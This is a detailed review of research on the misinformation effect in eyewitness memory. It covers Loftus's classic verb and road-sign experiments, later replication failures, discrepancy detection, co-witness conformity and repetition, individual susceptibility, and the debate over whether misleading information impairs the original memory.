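# The misinformation effect in memory, and what it implies for edited and synthetic media

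## What the misinformation effect is and how it is measured

The misinformation effect is a drop in the accuracy of people's reports about an event after they receive false information about it, compared with the reports of people who did not. For example, someone watches a car stop at a stop sign, later reads a question that mentions a yield sign, and then reports having seen a yield sign. Psychologists use the term post-event information for anything a person learns about an event after it happened, true or false. Witnesses get it from police questions, one another and the news, and now also from edited photographs and AI-generated video. In the early 1970s, the American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began studying how post-event information changes people's accounts. Researchers were using the name "misinformation effect" by the late 1980s, according to *The history of an idea* (Loftus,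 Sutton and colleagues, 2025).

Published definitions differ on whether the misinformation effect is an impairment of memory itself, a question that has divided researchers. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (2005), a review of the first thirty years of work, defines the effect as an "impairment in memory for the past" that follows misleading information. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), defines it as reduced accuracy after exposure to misinformation. Reduced accuracy is the safer definition because experimenters can count wrong answers but cannot inspect a memory directly. The claim that the memory itself is impaired needs separate evidence.

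Encoding is taking an experience into memory, and retrieval is bringing it back later. A witness who never looked at a road sign did not encode it, while one who looked but cannot now recall it has trouble with retrieval. Memory researchers more often describe retrieval as reconstruction than as the playback of a recording, which is how many people picture it. The person builds an account from what they encoded, their general knowledge of how such events go, and what they have learned since. The account is usually good enough. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. The term covers everything from a wrong road sign to a whole childhood event that never took place.

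### The verb experiments

In the best-known early demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents, each 5 to 30 seconds long. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and then answered specific questions. Nine of them read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Each of four other groups of nine read the question with a different verb in place of "hit".

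| Verb in the question | Average speed estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| contacted | 31.8 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| smashed | 40.8 |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds of 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour. The average estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1. Doubling the real speed from 20 to 40 raised the estimates by two miles per hour at most, while changing the verb changed them by nine.

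Loftus and Palmer proposed two explanations for this. The verb might have swayed the answer of a student who was torn between 30 and 40 mph, without changing what the student remembered. Or it might have altered the memory, so that the student recalled a worse crash. If the memory had changed, they reasoned, people should also "remember" other details that fit a bad crash.

A new group of 150 students watched a film of under a minute containing a four-second accident with several cars. Fifty then answered a question about how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, fifty answered the same question with "hit" instead, and fifty answered no question about speed. The "smashed" group's estimates averaged 10.46 miles per hour and the "hit" group's 8.00. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?"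 The film showed no broken glass, but sixteen of the fifty "smashed" students said yes (32%), against seven of the "hit" students (14%) and six of those who had not answered a speed question (12%).

The higher speed estimates did not fully account for the extra yes answers. When Loftus and Palmer compared students who had given similar estimates, the "smashed" students still reported glass more often, by about 12 percentage points on average. They proposed that information from the event and information supplied afterwards merge over time until "all we have is one 'memory'" and people can't tell which source a detail came from. Psychologists now call judging where a remembered detail came from source monitoring. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said there was no glass.

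Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the verb's effect. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents*, list earlier attempts. Read and colleagues found no difference between "smashed", "hit" and "bumped" in 1978, and McAllister and colleagues found no effect in 1988. Read and Bruce (1984) found one only in certain contexts, such as when the setting of the accident was unfamiliar. Lipscomb and colleagues (1985) found one among seventh and eighth graders but not among younger children or college students. Raghunath, Fultz and Sanchez (2021), in *Car Crash Speed Estimates Not Biased by Leading Questions*, found no difference between "smashed into" and "made contact", using videos and still images of higher and lower quality. However, *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* cites a successful replication by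 MacLin.

Holmes and colleagues noticed that every published repetition had left out a step of the original procedure, in which students wrote an account of the accident before estimating the speed, so they restored it. They registered their methods and analysis plans in advance, and across their experiments 1,204 people watched a nine-second video of a two-car accident. In the first two experiments, some participants described the accident in writing while others listed countries and capitals, and then all of them answered a speed question worded with either "smashed into" or "hit". The verb had no reliable effect in either experiment, whether or not participants had written a description. The third experiment used "smashed" and "contacted", which participants had rated as far apart in severity, and again there was no overall effect. Ratings of damage and injury did not shift with the verb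 either.

The researchers did find that people who wrote shorter descriptions were more likely to show the original effect, in the first two experiments and again in the third, perhaps because they remembered the accident less well and the word influenced them more. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers say it needs confirming. They also point out that they ran the study online with one clip, and that people today have seen far more crashes on screens than students had in 1974.

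The speed result therefore looks fragile. Each average in the original table is based on nine people, and the difference did not appear with more than a thousand. Holmes and colleagues did not retest the broken-glass result, since they did not bring anyone back a week later to ask about a detail that was never there. Most research on the misinformation effect uses another method.

### The three-stage design

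The word "smashed" implies severity without stating anything plainly false. A cleaner measurement needs a detail with a known right answer and a suggestion that contradicts it. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) used both in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, and their procedure became the model for hundreds of later studies.

In the event stage, participants watched 30 colour slides, each for about three seconds. The slides showed a red Datsun driving along a side street to an intersection, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian on the crosswalk. Half the participants saw a stop sign at the intersection, and the other half saw a yield sign.

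In the second stage, participants received the post-event information through a 20-item questionnaire. The seventeenth question asked whether a second car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign. Because the question is about the passing car and merely presupposes the sign, a reader thinking about the other car has little reason to examine that detail.

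Participants spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story and then took the test. The experimenters projected 15 pairs of slides, and participants picked the slide in each pair that they thought they had seen. In the critical pair, one slide showed the Datsun at a stop sign and the other showed it at a yield sign.

The form of the test matters. In a pilot experiment with 129 people, the researchers had shown the slides one at a time and asked for a yes or no to each. Misled participants said yes to the slide they had seen 71% of the time and to the slide they had not seen 70% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. But most people in the pilot, misled or not, said yes to whichever slide came first, which made the result hard to interpret. Making people choose between the slides removes that problem. It also sets a clear baseline, because a person who remembers nothing and guesses will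 be right half the time.

### Calculating the effect

The size of the effect is the control group's accuracy minus the misled group's accuracy, so it depends heavily on who is in the control group.

In their first experiment, Loftus, Miller and Burns tested 195 students. Of those whose questionnaire mentioned the correct sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose questionnaire mentioned the wrong sign. This 34-point difference overstates the harm done by the false information, because accurate post-event information can raise scores by reminding people of what they saw or telling them the answer.

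The second experiment added a control group, whose critical question mentioned only "the intersection". Each of the three groups had 30 people. In the control group, 19 people (63%) chose correctly, compared with 21 (70%) of those given accurate information and 13 (43%) of those given misleading information. The misinformation effect is the difference between the control and misled groups, which is 20 percentage points. Using the accurately informed group as the baseline would have given 27 points.

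| Experiment | Accurate information | No information | Misleading information | Gap from accurate | Gap from none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: signs, 195 people | 75% | no such group | 41% | 34 points | – |
| 2: signs, 90 people | 70% | 63% | 43% | 27 points | 20 points |
| 5: other objects, 80 people | no such group | 70.8% | 55.3% | – | 15.5 points |

The same calculation works for the broken-glass answers. The correct answer was "no", so the students who had not answered a speed question were 88% accurate and the "smashed" group was 68% accurate, which again gives an effect of 20 points.

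In groups of thirty, a gap of six people is weak evidence on its own, because one that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the questionnaire had no effect. The fifth experiment adds support by showing that the result does not depend on road signs. Participants saw new slides with four critical details, such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and then read a description supposedly written by another viewer who had had longer to look. For some details, the description named the wrong object, such as a shovel instead of the skis. Accuracy dropped less than it had with the signs in the second experiment. Loftus, Miller and Burns suggest that this is because stop signs all look alike, whereas the shovel a person imagines while reading may not match the one in the test slide, which lets them reject it.

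The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. The average effect is 0.735 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), which psychologists would call fairly large. Results vary a great deal from study to study, and about 92% of the variation reflects something other than sampling chance. One source is the accuracy of the control group, which receives no misinformation. The more accurate this group is, the larger the effect tends to be, which makes sense, since people who are close to guessing have little accuracy left to lose. The sign experiment, unlike the verb experiment, held up when Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated it online.

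### Forgetting, lying and mistaken belief

People forget road signs even when they are not misled, so the experiments include a control group that gets no information about the sign. In the third and largest of the 1978 experiments, researchers tested 648 students immediately or after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. In the control group, as many as 87% were right when tested straight after the slides, but by two days accuracy had fallen to 50%, the level of guessing. Over the four longer delays, 46% of misled participants were right if they had read the misleading question just after the slides, and 31.5% if they had read it just before the test. Forgetting alone would leave people split evenly between the two signs, but misled participants chose the wrong one more often.

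The researchers attribute the difference between 46% and 31.5% to faded memories being easier to alter. But people who read the question late had a fresher memory of the question as well as an older memory of the slides, and that could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would have meant varying both intervals independently, with nearly three times as many participants. The researchers explain in a footnote that colleagues were already distressed at how fast these experiments were using up the department's volunteers.

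Viewers may also get the sign wrong because they never noticed it, rather than because they forgot it. In the fourth experiment, 90 people saw the slides and then filled in a diagram of the scene from memory. Overall, 45% drew or named the right sign. When the diagram included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to that spot, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign got it right. So at least half of the viewers had encoded the sign. For the others, the questionnaire may have supplied a detail they had never noticed.

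Lying differs from the misinformation effect because a liar knows the true answer and gives another. A participant in an experiment might do something similar, remembering the stop sign but picking the yield sign mentioned in the questionnaire because that seems to be what the researcher wants. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such answers demand characteristics. To look for them, Loftus, Miller and Burns ended their second experiment by explaining its purpose and asking everyone which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, two (12%) now answered both questions correctly. Random guessing would produce two correct answers one time in six, so there is little sign that these people had secretly known the answer. The check is not decisive, since someone who has just picked the yield sign may not want to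 admit a minute later that it was wrong.

In everyday speech, "misinformation" mostly means false claims about the world, for instance that a vaccine causes some disease. People can accept such claims without having witnessed anything, whereas the misinformation effect concerns their reports of an event they did witness. Even then, a participant may choose the yield sign without picturing one, because they read about it in the questionnaire and assume the questionnaire is right. Memory researchers therefore distinguish belief, which is accepting that something happened, from recollection, which is the experience of remembering it. The forced choice between two slides doesn't separate them, because both lead to the same wrong answer.

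### Why courts took an interest

Courts had rules about leading questions, which suggest an answer to the witness, long before 1974. Loftus and Palmer presented their work as a study of how much such questions matter. Loftus also described the early experiments alongside an actual criminal case in a short 1974 article for the magazine *Psychology Today*. Lawyers who read it began asking her and other psychologists to analyse the memory issues in their cases and testify as expert witnesses. Misled witnesses are difficult for courts because they may be both sincere and confident. Participants in the 648-person experiment rated their confidence from 1 (sure) to 3 (guessing). They were generally surer when they were right, but those who had read the misleading question just before the test were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

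## When people notice misleading information and when they accept it

Some people who see a stop sign at a corner and then read that it was a yield sign will later report the yield sign. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, point to two earlier experiments in which about 40% of misled participants gave the false answer and about 60% gave the true one. They explain the split by discrepancy detection, which means noticing that new information conflicts with what one remembers. People who notice the conflict reject the false detail, while those who don't may accept it.

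If people reject misleading information when they notice that it conflicts with their memory, then anything that weakens the memory should make them easier to mislead. Hiding the conflict should have the same effect. Loftus found in 1981 that people were more likely to report a moustache that never existed when a question mentioned it in passing ("Did the tall intruder with the moustache say anything?") than when the question was about the moustache itself. In 1982 Greene, Flynn and Loftus found that people warned just before reading false information read it more slowly and remembered the event more accurately.

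### Reading quickly and reading slowly

Tousignant and colleagues tested the idea directly in four experiments with 570 people. Participants watched 24 slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet. They then read an account of the theft on a computer, one sentence at a time, supposedly to judge how well a graduate student had written it.

In the first experiment, 90 of the 180 students read an account with false details. They got 44% of the seven critical questions wrong, compared with 29% for students whose account left those details out. Among the misled students, slower readers did better on one of the two memory tests. On that test, students who wrongly attributed five of the false details to the slides had spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each critical sentence, compared with 10.1 seconds for students who wrongly attributed only one. On the other test, the link with reading speed was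 too weak to distinguish from chance.

The next 120 students read an account with a single false detail, which gave the victim's red-haired friend short, curly black hair. An experimenter then asked whether they had noticed any differences between the account and the slides. Seven of the 60 slower readers mentioned the hair, and one of the 60 faster readers did. Because careful people might both read slowly and remember well, the researchers then told another 90 people how fast to read. Five of the 45 slow readers mentioned the hair, and none of the 45 fast readers did. In the last experiment, 180 people read either slowly or fast and then took a memory test. Of the slow readers, 63% correctly chose red hair, compared with 48% of the fast readers.

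Reading speed seems to matter. But about nine in ten of the people told to read slowly did not mention the conflict, even though most slow readers in the last experiment got the answer right. Some must have guessed, since the test offered only two answers. Others may have remembered the red hair without noticing the conflict, or noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. Slow reading also does not seem to have given full protection. The last experiment had no group that read a neutral account, but in the first experiment 74% of the students who read one got the hair right.

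The researchers doubt that paying more attention always helps people resist misleading information. Someone who barely reads a false detail will not remember it, and someone who studies it will probably notice that it is false. The reader most at risk pays enough attention to remember the detail but too little to question it.

### Weak memories

Letting time pass is the most obvious way to weaken a memory, though the delay results in the 1978 sign experiments allow another explanation. According to *Self-delivered misinformation*, the misinformation effect tends to be larger when the false information comes long after the event and shortly before the memory test, and larger for peripheral details than for central ones. Twenty minutes seems too short to matter. In the wallet experiment, some students spent that long on another task between the slides and the account, and the false details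 misled them no more than they misled the others.

Being "easier to mislead" can mean two things, and the separate details in the wallet experiment show the difference.

| False detail | Wrong without misinformation | Wrong with misinformation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief had a beard | 7% | 33% | 26 points |
| The thief knocked down both bags | 11% | 27% | 16 points |
| Both witnesses wore striped shawls | 24% | 38% | 14 points |
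| The friend had black hair | 26% | 48% | 22 points |
| The overhanging sign was a restaurant's | 41% | 41% | 0 points |
| The thief used his right hand | 42% | 49% | 7 points |
| The shirt in the window was white | 54% | 74% | 20 points |

Nearly everyone who read the neutral account knew that the thief had no beard, and misled students resisted that suggestion better than most of the other false suggestions. Yet the beard produced the largest misinformation effect. The fifty-year meta-analysis found the same pattern across studies. A weak memory can therefore lead more people to give the false answer without increasing the misinformation effect.

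Sleep loss and alcohol can weaken a memory as it forms. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment by Frenda and others (2014) in which people who saw a crime while short of sleep later reported more false details. Sleep loss that began after the crime and ended before people encountered the misinformation did not have the same effect. Discrepancy detection predicts this result, since only the people who were tired during the crime had a poor memory of it to check the misinformation against.

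Studies of alcohol have produced conflicting findings. Evans and others (2019) showed people a staged theft and interviewed them a week later, when everyone was sober. People who had been drunk during the theft were more likely to accept misleading suggestions in the interview. But Jores and others (2019) pooled many studies and found that drinking before an event did not significantly increase the number of wrong details people recalled. In *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, Bartlett, Albery and colleagues (2022) showed 67 pubgoers a mock crime and then a video of a witness whose statement mixed true and false details. More intoxicated people gave less complete and less accurate accounts, but were no more likely to report the false details.

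Part of the conflict may come from when people were drunk. Loftus and colleagues cite a review by Davis and Fromme, who conclude that people who are drunk during the event usually accept more misinformation. People who drink afterwards and are drunk when they encounter the misinformation can be more resistant to it, presumably because they process it poorly, like the reader who barely takes in the false sentence. If the pubgoers were as drunk during the witness statement as during the crime video, the two effects may have offset each other. With 67 people, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

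### Other witnesses and repetition

Witnesses often get false details from one another. To study this, researchers show two people slightly different versions of a film, let them believe they saw the same one, have them discuss it and then question each person alone. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) uses a version adapted for online use, in which a thief puts on a red cap in one film and a black cap in the other. Psychologists use the term memory conformity when one person's statement changes what the other reports. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites an experiment by Gabbert and colleagues in which 71% of witnesses who had discussed the film reported things that were not in the version they had watched. *The intoxicated co-witness* (Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues, 2021) also found that people who had talked in pairs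 recalled more misleading details than people who had recalled the event alone.

The effect occurs in more than one country, and online as well as face to face. Ito and others ran a co-witness experiment in ten countries in 2019, and Loftus and colleagues cite it as evidence that discussion makes witnesses' memories conform. *The impact of internal and external influences on memory and their relevance* (Battista, Curci and colleagues, 2024) describes the online effect that Kękuś and colleagues found as comparable to the one in person. However, Vredeveldt and others found that interviewing two witnesses together made their testimony more accurate, because partners can weed out each other's errors.

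The detection account also doesn't fully explain what happens in conversation. When one witness says red and the other says black, both may notice the conflict immediately, but they still have to decide who is right. A person with a hazy memory may reasonably defer to someone who sounds sure.

People who hear a false detail from several witnesses also hear it several times, and many studies of conformity cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of witnesses. Mitchell and Zaragoza (1996) varied repetition on its own. Their participants watched a police training film of a burglary and a car chase, then answered questions that mentioned each false detail once, three times or not at all. Participants were more likely to say they had seen a detail in the film if they had met it three times rather than once. They were even more likely to say so if the three exposures were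 in print, on audiotape and on videotape rather than all in one form.

O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of repeating misinformation from the effect of having more people give it. They showed 267 students a 20-minute excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery, followed by transcripts of three witness interviews. Depending on the group, each false detail appeared in one transcript or in all three, and the transcripts came from one witness or from three. Accuracy on the details students were misled about was 56% after one exposure and 46% after three. It was 49% with one witness and 52% with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

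The researchers thought a number on a cover page might be too easy to overlook, so they then filmed the interviews with three actresses who differed in hair, voice and manner. Among 268 new participants, three exposures again lowered accuracy, from 61% to 54%, and the number of witnesses again made no difference. However, three exposures did not reliably lower accuracy compared with single exposures spread across all three interviews (54% against 57%).

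O'Donnell and colleagues also pooled 19 results from 12 studies and found that repeating misleading information lowers accuracy by 0.38 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.59. The number of witnesses who supplied the information had an average effect of −0.01 across eight results. All eight come from the team's own experiments and the earlier one whose procedure they followed, so they don't rule out an effect in live conversation. The team suggests that people rely on how easily a detail comes to mind and pay little attention to how many people supplied it.

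In most studies, repeating a false detail makes people more likely to accept it. A simple version of discrepancy detection predicts the opposite, because each encounter gives a person another chance to notice the error. The results suggest that familiarity increases acceptance more than extra scrutiny reduces it. Nearly all of these studies stop at two or three repetitions, and O'Donnell and colleagues allow that a larger number might start to raise suspicion.

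### Blatant contradictions

A false detail that plainly contradicts what people saw should be the easiest to notice. In 1979 Loftus reported that participants did not accept a blatantly false detail, and that those who received one were also less likely to accept subtler false details than participants who received only the subtle ones. Researchers often cited this second finding, the inoculation effect, as evidence that spotting a blatant error puts people on guard, as a warning would.

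O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, could not reproduce either finding. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. The first experiment repeated the original design, giving some participants four subtle false details and others the same four plus a blatant one. The second used a video instead of slides, mixed four false details with four neutral ones, and varied whether participants took a memory test before encountering the misinformation. Both samples were large enough to detect the effects Loftus had reported. O'Donnell and Chan also analysed the data in many defensible ways to see whether the result depended on their choices. The blatant detail gave no significant protection in most of those analyses, but it did in a few.

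One old experiment supports the inoculation effect, and two newer, larger ones are evidence against it. The other finding matters more for the theory, because the detection account depends on people rejecting what they can see is false. The account could still hold if a contradiction can be obvious to the experimenter but escape the participant, much as most of the slow readers never mentioned the black hair. It would then be hard to predict which details people will catch. Even when people do notice, they may still be misled. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* cites research in which people who detected discrepancies were less susceptible to misinformation but not immune.

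### Who is susceptible

If detecting misinformation depends on remembering the event well, people who remember it better should be harder to mislead. Age differences partly fit this prediction. In a meta-analysis, Wylie and others found that adults over 65 are moderately more prone to the misinformation effect than younger adults. Children are often, but not always, more suggestible than adults. In some studies they were less inclined to fill in a detail just because it was plausible, since they know less about how events usually go.

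*Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) reviewed the evidence on mental abilities in adults and found only nine usable studies, which reported 23 results. In 21 of these, people with higher ability tended to be at least slightly less susceptible. Eleven of the 23 results come from a single experiment by Zhu and others with 436 students in China. In that experiment, the correlation with susceptibility was −0.35 for a test of abstract reasoning, −0.29 for a test of visual perception, −0.17 for working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and −0.13 for verbal intelligence. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 12% of the differences in susceptibility between people.

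The count of 21 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Parker and others found that working memory helped only participants who believed they had taken a drug that sharpens thinking. Greene and others found that it helped only when the film was visually demanding. The largest study, with 1,165 people, was also the only one with an analysis plan registered in advance, and it found no link between vocabulary scores and susceptibility. Brassil and colleagues add that nobody has established at which stage ability has its effect. It might help people take in the event, notice the false detail or work out later where each detail came from.

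People with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall events from their own lives in extraordinary detail, often decades later. Patihis and others (2013) found that such people accepted misinformation as often as ordinary participants did. Loftus and colleagues take this as a sign that virtually everyone's memory is open to suggestion. Brassil and colleagues are more cautious, because the ability seems to cover only a person's own life and may not help with remembering a filmed crime. If these people remember such a film no better than anyone else, discrepancy detection gives no reason to expect them to resist misinformation about it. The result therefore shows only that an exceptional memory for one's own past does not protect against misinformation about other things.

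People who are prone to one kind of false memory are not necessarily prone to others. Nichols and Loftus (2019) showed people a video of a man wandering through a house and handling objects such as a can of Coke, and told some of them that the can was a Pepsi. Those who accepted the false details were not especially likely to "remember" a word missing from a list of related words, or to become surer that something had happened after imagining it. Other researchers have also found only weak links between such tasks. Greene and Murphy reviewed this work in a 2025 book and concluded that "there is no false memory trait".

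That conclusion is about susceptibility across different tasks, but within one kind of task people are fairly consistent. Zhu and others gave their students two misinformation tests with different events, and the scores correlated at 0.58. Some people seem reliably easier to mislead about an event they witnessed, whether because they take in less of it or check less carefully.

The distinction matters in court, where experts sometimes use the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale to argue that a person is or is not suggestible. The person hears or reads a short story, answers misleading questions about it, is told that some answers were wrong and answers again. Loftus and colleagues doubt that a high score is a good guide to how the person would respond to a different kind of pressure, such as the situation that brought them to court.

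## Does misinformation damage the original memory?

A witness who reports a yield sign may have lost the memory of the stop sign, or may still have it. Loftus's early view was that the new information changes the memory itself, by replacing the old detail or blending with it. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, call replacement "destructive updating" and contrast it with coexistence, in which the memory of the stop sign survives but the newer information keeps people from reaching it. Both are forms of memory impairment, in which misinformation not only changes what people answer but also damages the original memory or makes it harder to reach.

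Overwriting was the more controversial idea. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) explain in *Misinformation and Memory* that textbooks of the time treated stored memories as permanent and attributed forgetting to trouble with retrieval.

Some early evidence for blending came from colours. In 1977 Loftus showed people slides of an accident in which a green car drives past without stopping, and some of them later read that the car was blue. Everyone then picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips. People who had read "blue" tended to choose blue or bluish green. Choosing bluish green suggests that a person has kept something of the original colour and shifted it towards the suggested one. But someone who remembered seeing a green car and reading about a blue one might also choose a colour in between. Loftus and colleagues doubt that people do this deliberately, because participants are so sure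 of their blended answers, but they accept that this does not prove there is only one memory.

### How accuracy can fall while memory stays intact

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that no experiment had yet shown memory impairment, because misinformation can lower test scores without affecting what people remember of the event. In their experiments, participants watched slides of a maintenance man who came to an office to repair a chair. Some participants saw him use a hammer. A written account then called it a screwdriver for the misled group and just a tool for the control group. The usual test would ask both groups to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver.

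Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people remember the hammer and the other 60 do not, perhaps because they never noticed it. In the control group, the 60 guess and 30 of them are right, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, 40 people still remember the hammer and choose it, but 30 of the other 60 recall reading "screwdriver" and choose that. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, so the group scores 55%. Accuracy is 15 points lower even though the misinformation did not damage anyone's memory of the hammer.

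The score could fall further if some people remember both tools. A person who recalls seeing a hammer and reading about a screwdriver may decide that whoever wrote the account knew better. If 10 of the 40 who remember the hammer reason this way, the misled group scores 45%, again with no damage to anyone's memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's solution was a modified test, which offers the original detail and a new one but leaves out the suggested one. Here, people choose between a hammer and a wrench. Those who recall reading "screwdriver" but don't remember the hammer have to guess, like everyone else who doesn't remember it. If misinformation does no damage, both groups score 70%. If it makes 10 people in 100 forget the hammer, then 30 remember it instead of 40, the other 70 guess, and the misled group scores 65%.

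With the usual test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found that misled people did worse than controls, as Loftus had found. With the modified test, they found no statistically significant difference in any of six experiments. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) list the scores in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*.

| Experiment | Controls correct | Misled correct | Gap |
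|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| 2 | 77% | 71% | 6 points |
| 3 | 73% | 77% | −4 points |
| 4 | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
| 5 | 68% | 70% | −2 points |
| 6 | 77% | 71% | 6 points |
| Average | 74.5% | 71.5% | 3 points |

McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no reason to believe misinformation impairs either the original memory or access to it. Their results do rule out routine erasure of the original, since misled people would then have scored close to 50%, but a smaller loss could still have occurred. Misled people scored 5 to 7 points lower in four of the six experiments, and in the invented example a 5-point gap means that 10 people in 100 have lost the memory.

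### Was the test too insensitive?

Loftus and colleagues replied that the modified test could miss small impairments. With only two options, half the people who no longer remember the hammer will choose it by luck, so the difference in scores between groups is only half the difference in how many people remember it. If each person answered one question, researchers would need nearly 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65%. About 160 per group would be enough for a drop to 55%.

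They suggested a test in which people divide 100 points among four options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the others 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each option 25. William Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with this kind of test for his 1985 honours thesis. Misled people did worse than controls, even on the modified test.

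Benzing's results also support part of McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument, because the misinformation effect was much smaller on the modified test than on the usual one. Loftus and colleagues concede that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never encoded the original detail and tend to choose the suggested one.

They also objected that the modified test gives people with a blended memory no suitable answer. Someone whose memory combines features of a hammer and a screwdriver has to choose between a hammer and a wrench, and neither matches. In 1983, Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron had shown people a yellow yield sign and told some of them it was a stop sign. Some participants then took the usual test, while others chose between a yellow yield sign and a red one, which blended the two signs. Misled people did worse than controls even when choosing between the two yield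 signs.

McCloskey and Zaragoza thought the signs were a poor choice. Stop signs are red, so a person who remembered only reading "stop sign" would pick the red yield sign as the closest match. Loftus and colleagues thought the choice was ideal because a red yield sign combines the shape people saw with the colour of the sign they read about. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because a person with a blended memory and a person who never noticed the sign would give the same answer.

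### Asking about one item at a time

In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) replaced the choice between two items with true-or-false statements. They showed 72 Stanford students the office slides and gave them a written account that was wrong about either a soft drink or a magazine. The other item served as each student's control. For example, a student might see a can of Coke and read about a can of 7-Up, while Sunkist appeared in neither. The students then judged 32 statements about the slides, including a separate one for each brand.

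| Share who said the brand was in the slides | Controls | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Brand in the slides | 65% | 43% |
| Brand mentioned only in the account | – | 62% |
| Brand in neither | 24% | 24% |

Misled students were less likely to recognise the brand they had seen, and more of them accepted the false brand than the real one. Tversky and Tuchin took this as evidence that misinformation affects memory for the original. Julie Falmagne repeated the experiment with small changes and got the same pattern.

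Tversky and Tuchin also offered an explanation for McCloskey and Zaragoza's results. Both groups were good at rejecting an entirely new brand. A person who is sure there was no Sunkist can choose Coke on the modified test without remembering the Coke, so the test may miss some of the harm to memory.

However, misled students might say no to Coke without having lost any memory. People who never noticed the Coke will sometimes guess yes, but if they read about a 7-Up and assume there was only one can, they will say no. McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested this to Tversky and Tuchin, who replied that the office was cluttered enough for two cans to be plausible, and that 19% of misled students said they had seen both the real brand and the false one. Someone who assumes there was one can and remembers a 7-Up should also reject a new brand, such as Sunkist. Misled students rejected the new brand exactly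 as often as controls did, so that assumption probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 65% to 43%.

Robert Belli avoided this difficulty in experiments he also published in 1989. Each participant answered a yes-or-no question about only one version of an item, either the original (the hammer) or a new one (the wrench). People who guess should say yes to the hammer and the wrench equally often, and people who have adopted the screwdriver should say no to both. Any extra yes answers for the hammer must therefore come from people who remember it.

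Loftus and Hoffman report Belli's estimate that 32.6% of the control group's answers about the original item were correct because of real memory, compared with 26% of the misled group's. This difference of 6.6 percentage points means that about one in five of the people who would have remembered the original no longer did. Loftus and Hoffman caution that this figure applies to one set of conditions, in which participants saw each slide for five seconds, received the misinformation five minutes later and took the test ten minutes after that.

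Tversky and Tuchin think people usually lose access to the original memory rather than losing the memory itself. They compare this to an old finding about word pairs, in which learning a new partner for a word makes the earlier partner harder to recall. The students who said yes to both brands fit this explanation, since both memories seem to have survived. But Tversky and Tuchin say they cannot rule out that the original memory was overwritten in some of the others.

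### Pooling the modified tests

In 1994, Payne and colleagues collected 48 results from 13 publications that used the modified test, and set aside four in which nearly everyone had answered correctly. Only 14 of the remaining 44 showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy among misled people, so most of the results, taken one at a time, supported McCloskey and Zaragoza. But average accuracy was 75.8% for controls and 71.7% for misled people, and a gap that consistent across the results would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Misled people did worse in 30 of the 40 results that were not ties.

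Two of the results that showed no effect came from Loftus's own laboratory. In a 1989 paper, Loftus, Donders, Hoffman and Schooler found that misled people did slightly better than controls on the modified test, scoring 68% against 64% in one comparison and 64% against 63% in the other.

If everyone either remembers the original or guesses, the pooled gap of 4.1 points means that about 52 in 100 controls remembered it, compared with 43 in 100 misled people. Among people who would otherwise have remembered, misinformation would have prevented about one in six from doing so, which is close to Belli's estimate of one in five.

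Payne and colleagues link the loss to how well people remember the event to begin with. Controls averaged 81.1% in the results with a significant effect and 73.6% in the others, a pattern like the one in the fifty-year meta-analysis. But controls who happen to guess well also widen the gap between themselves and the misled group, so chance alone could create this link. Payne and colleagues point out that chance alone should produce large gaps in the opposite direction about as often, and these are rare. This is good evidence that the average loss is real, but weaker evidence that better memory increases the loss, because a small constant loss combined with chance would also produce larger gaps where controls score higher.

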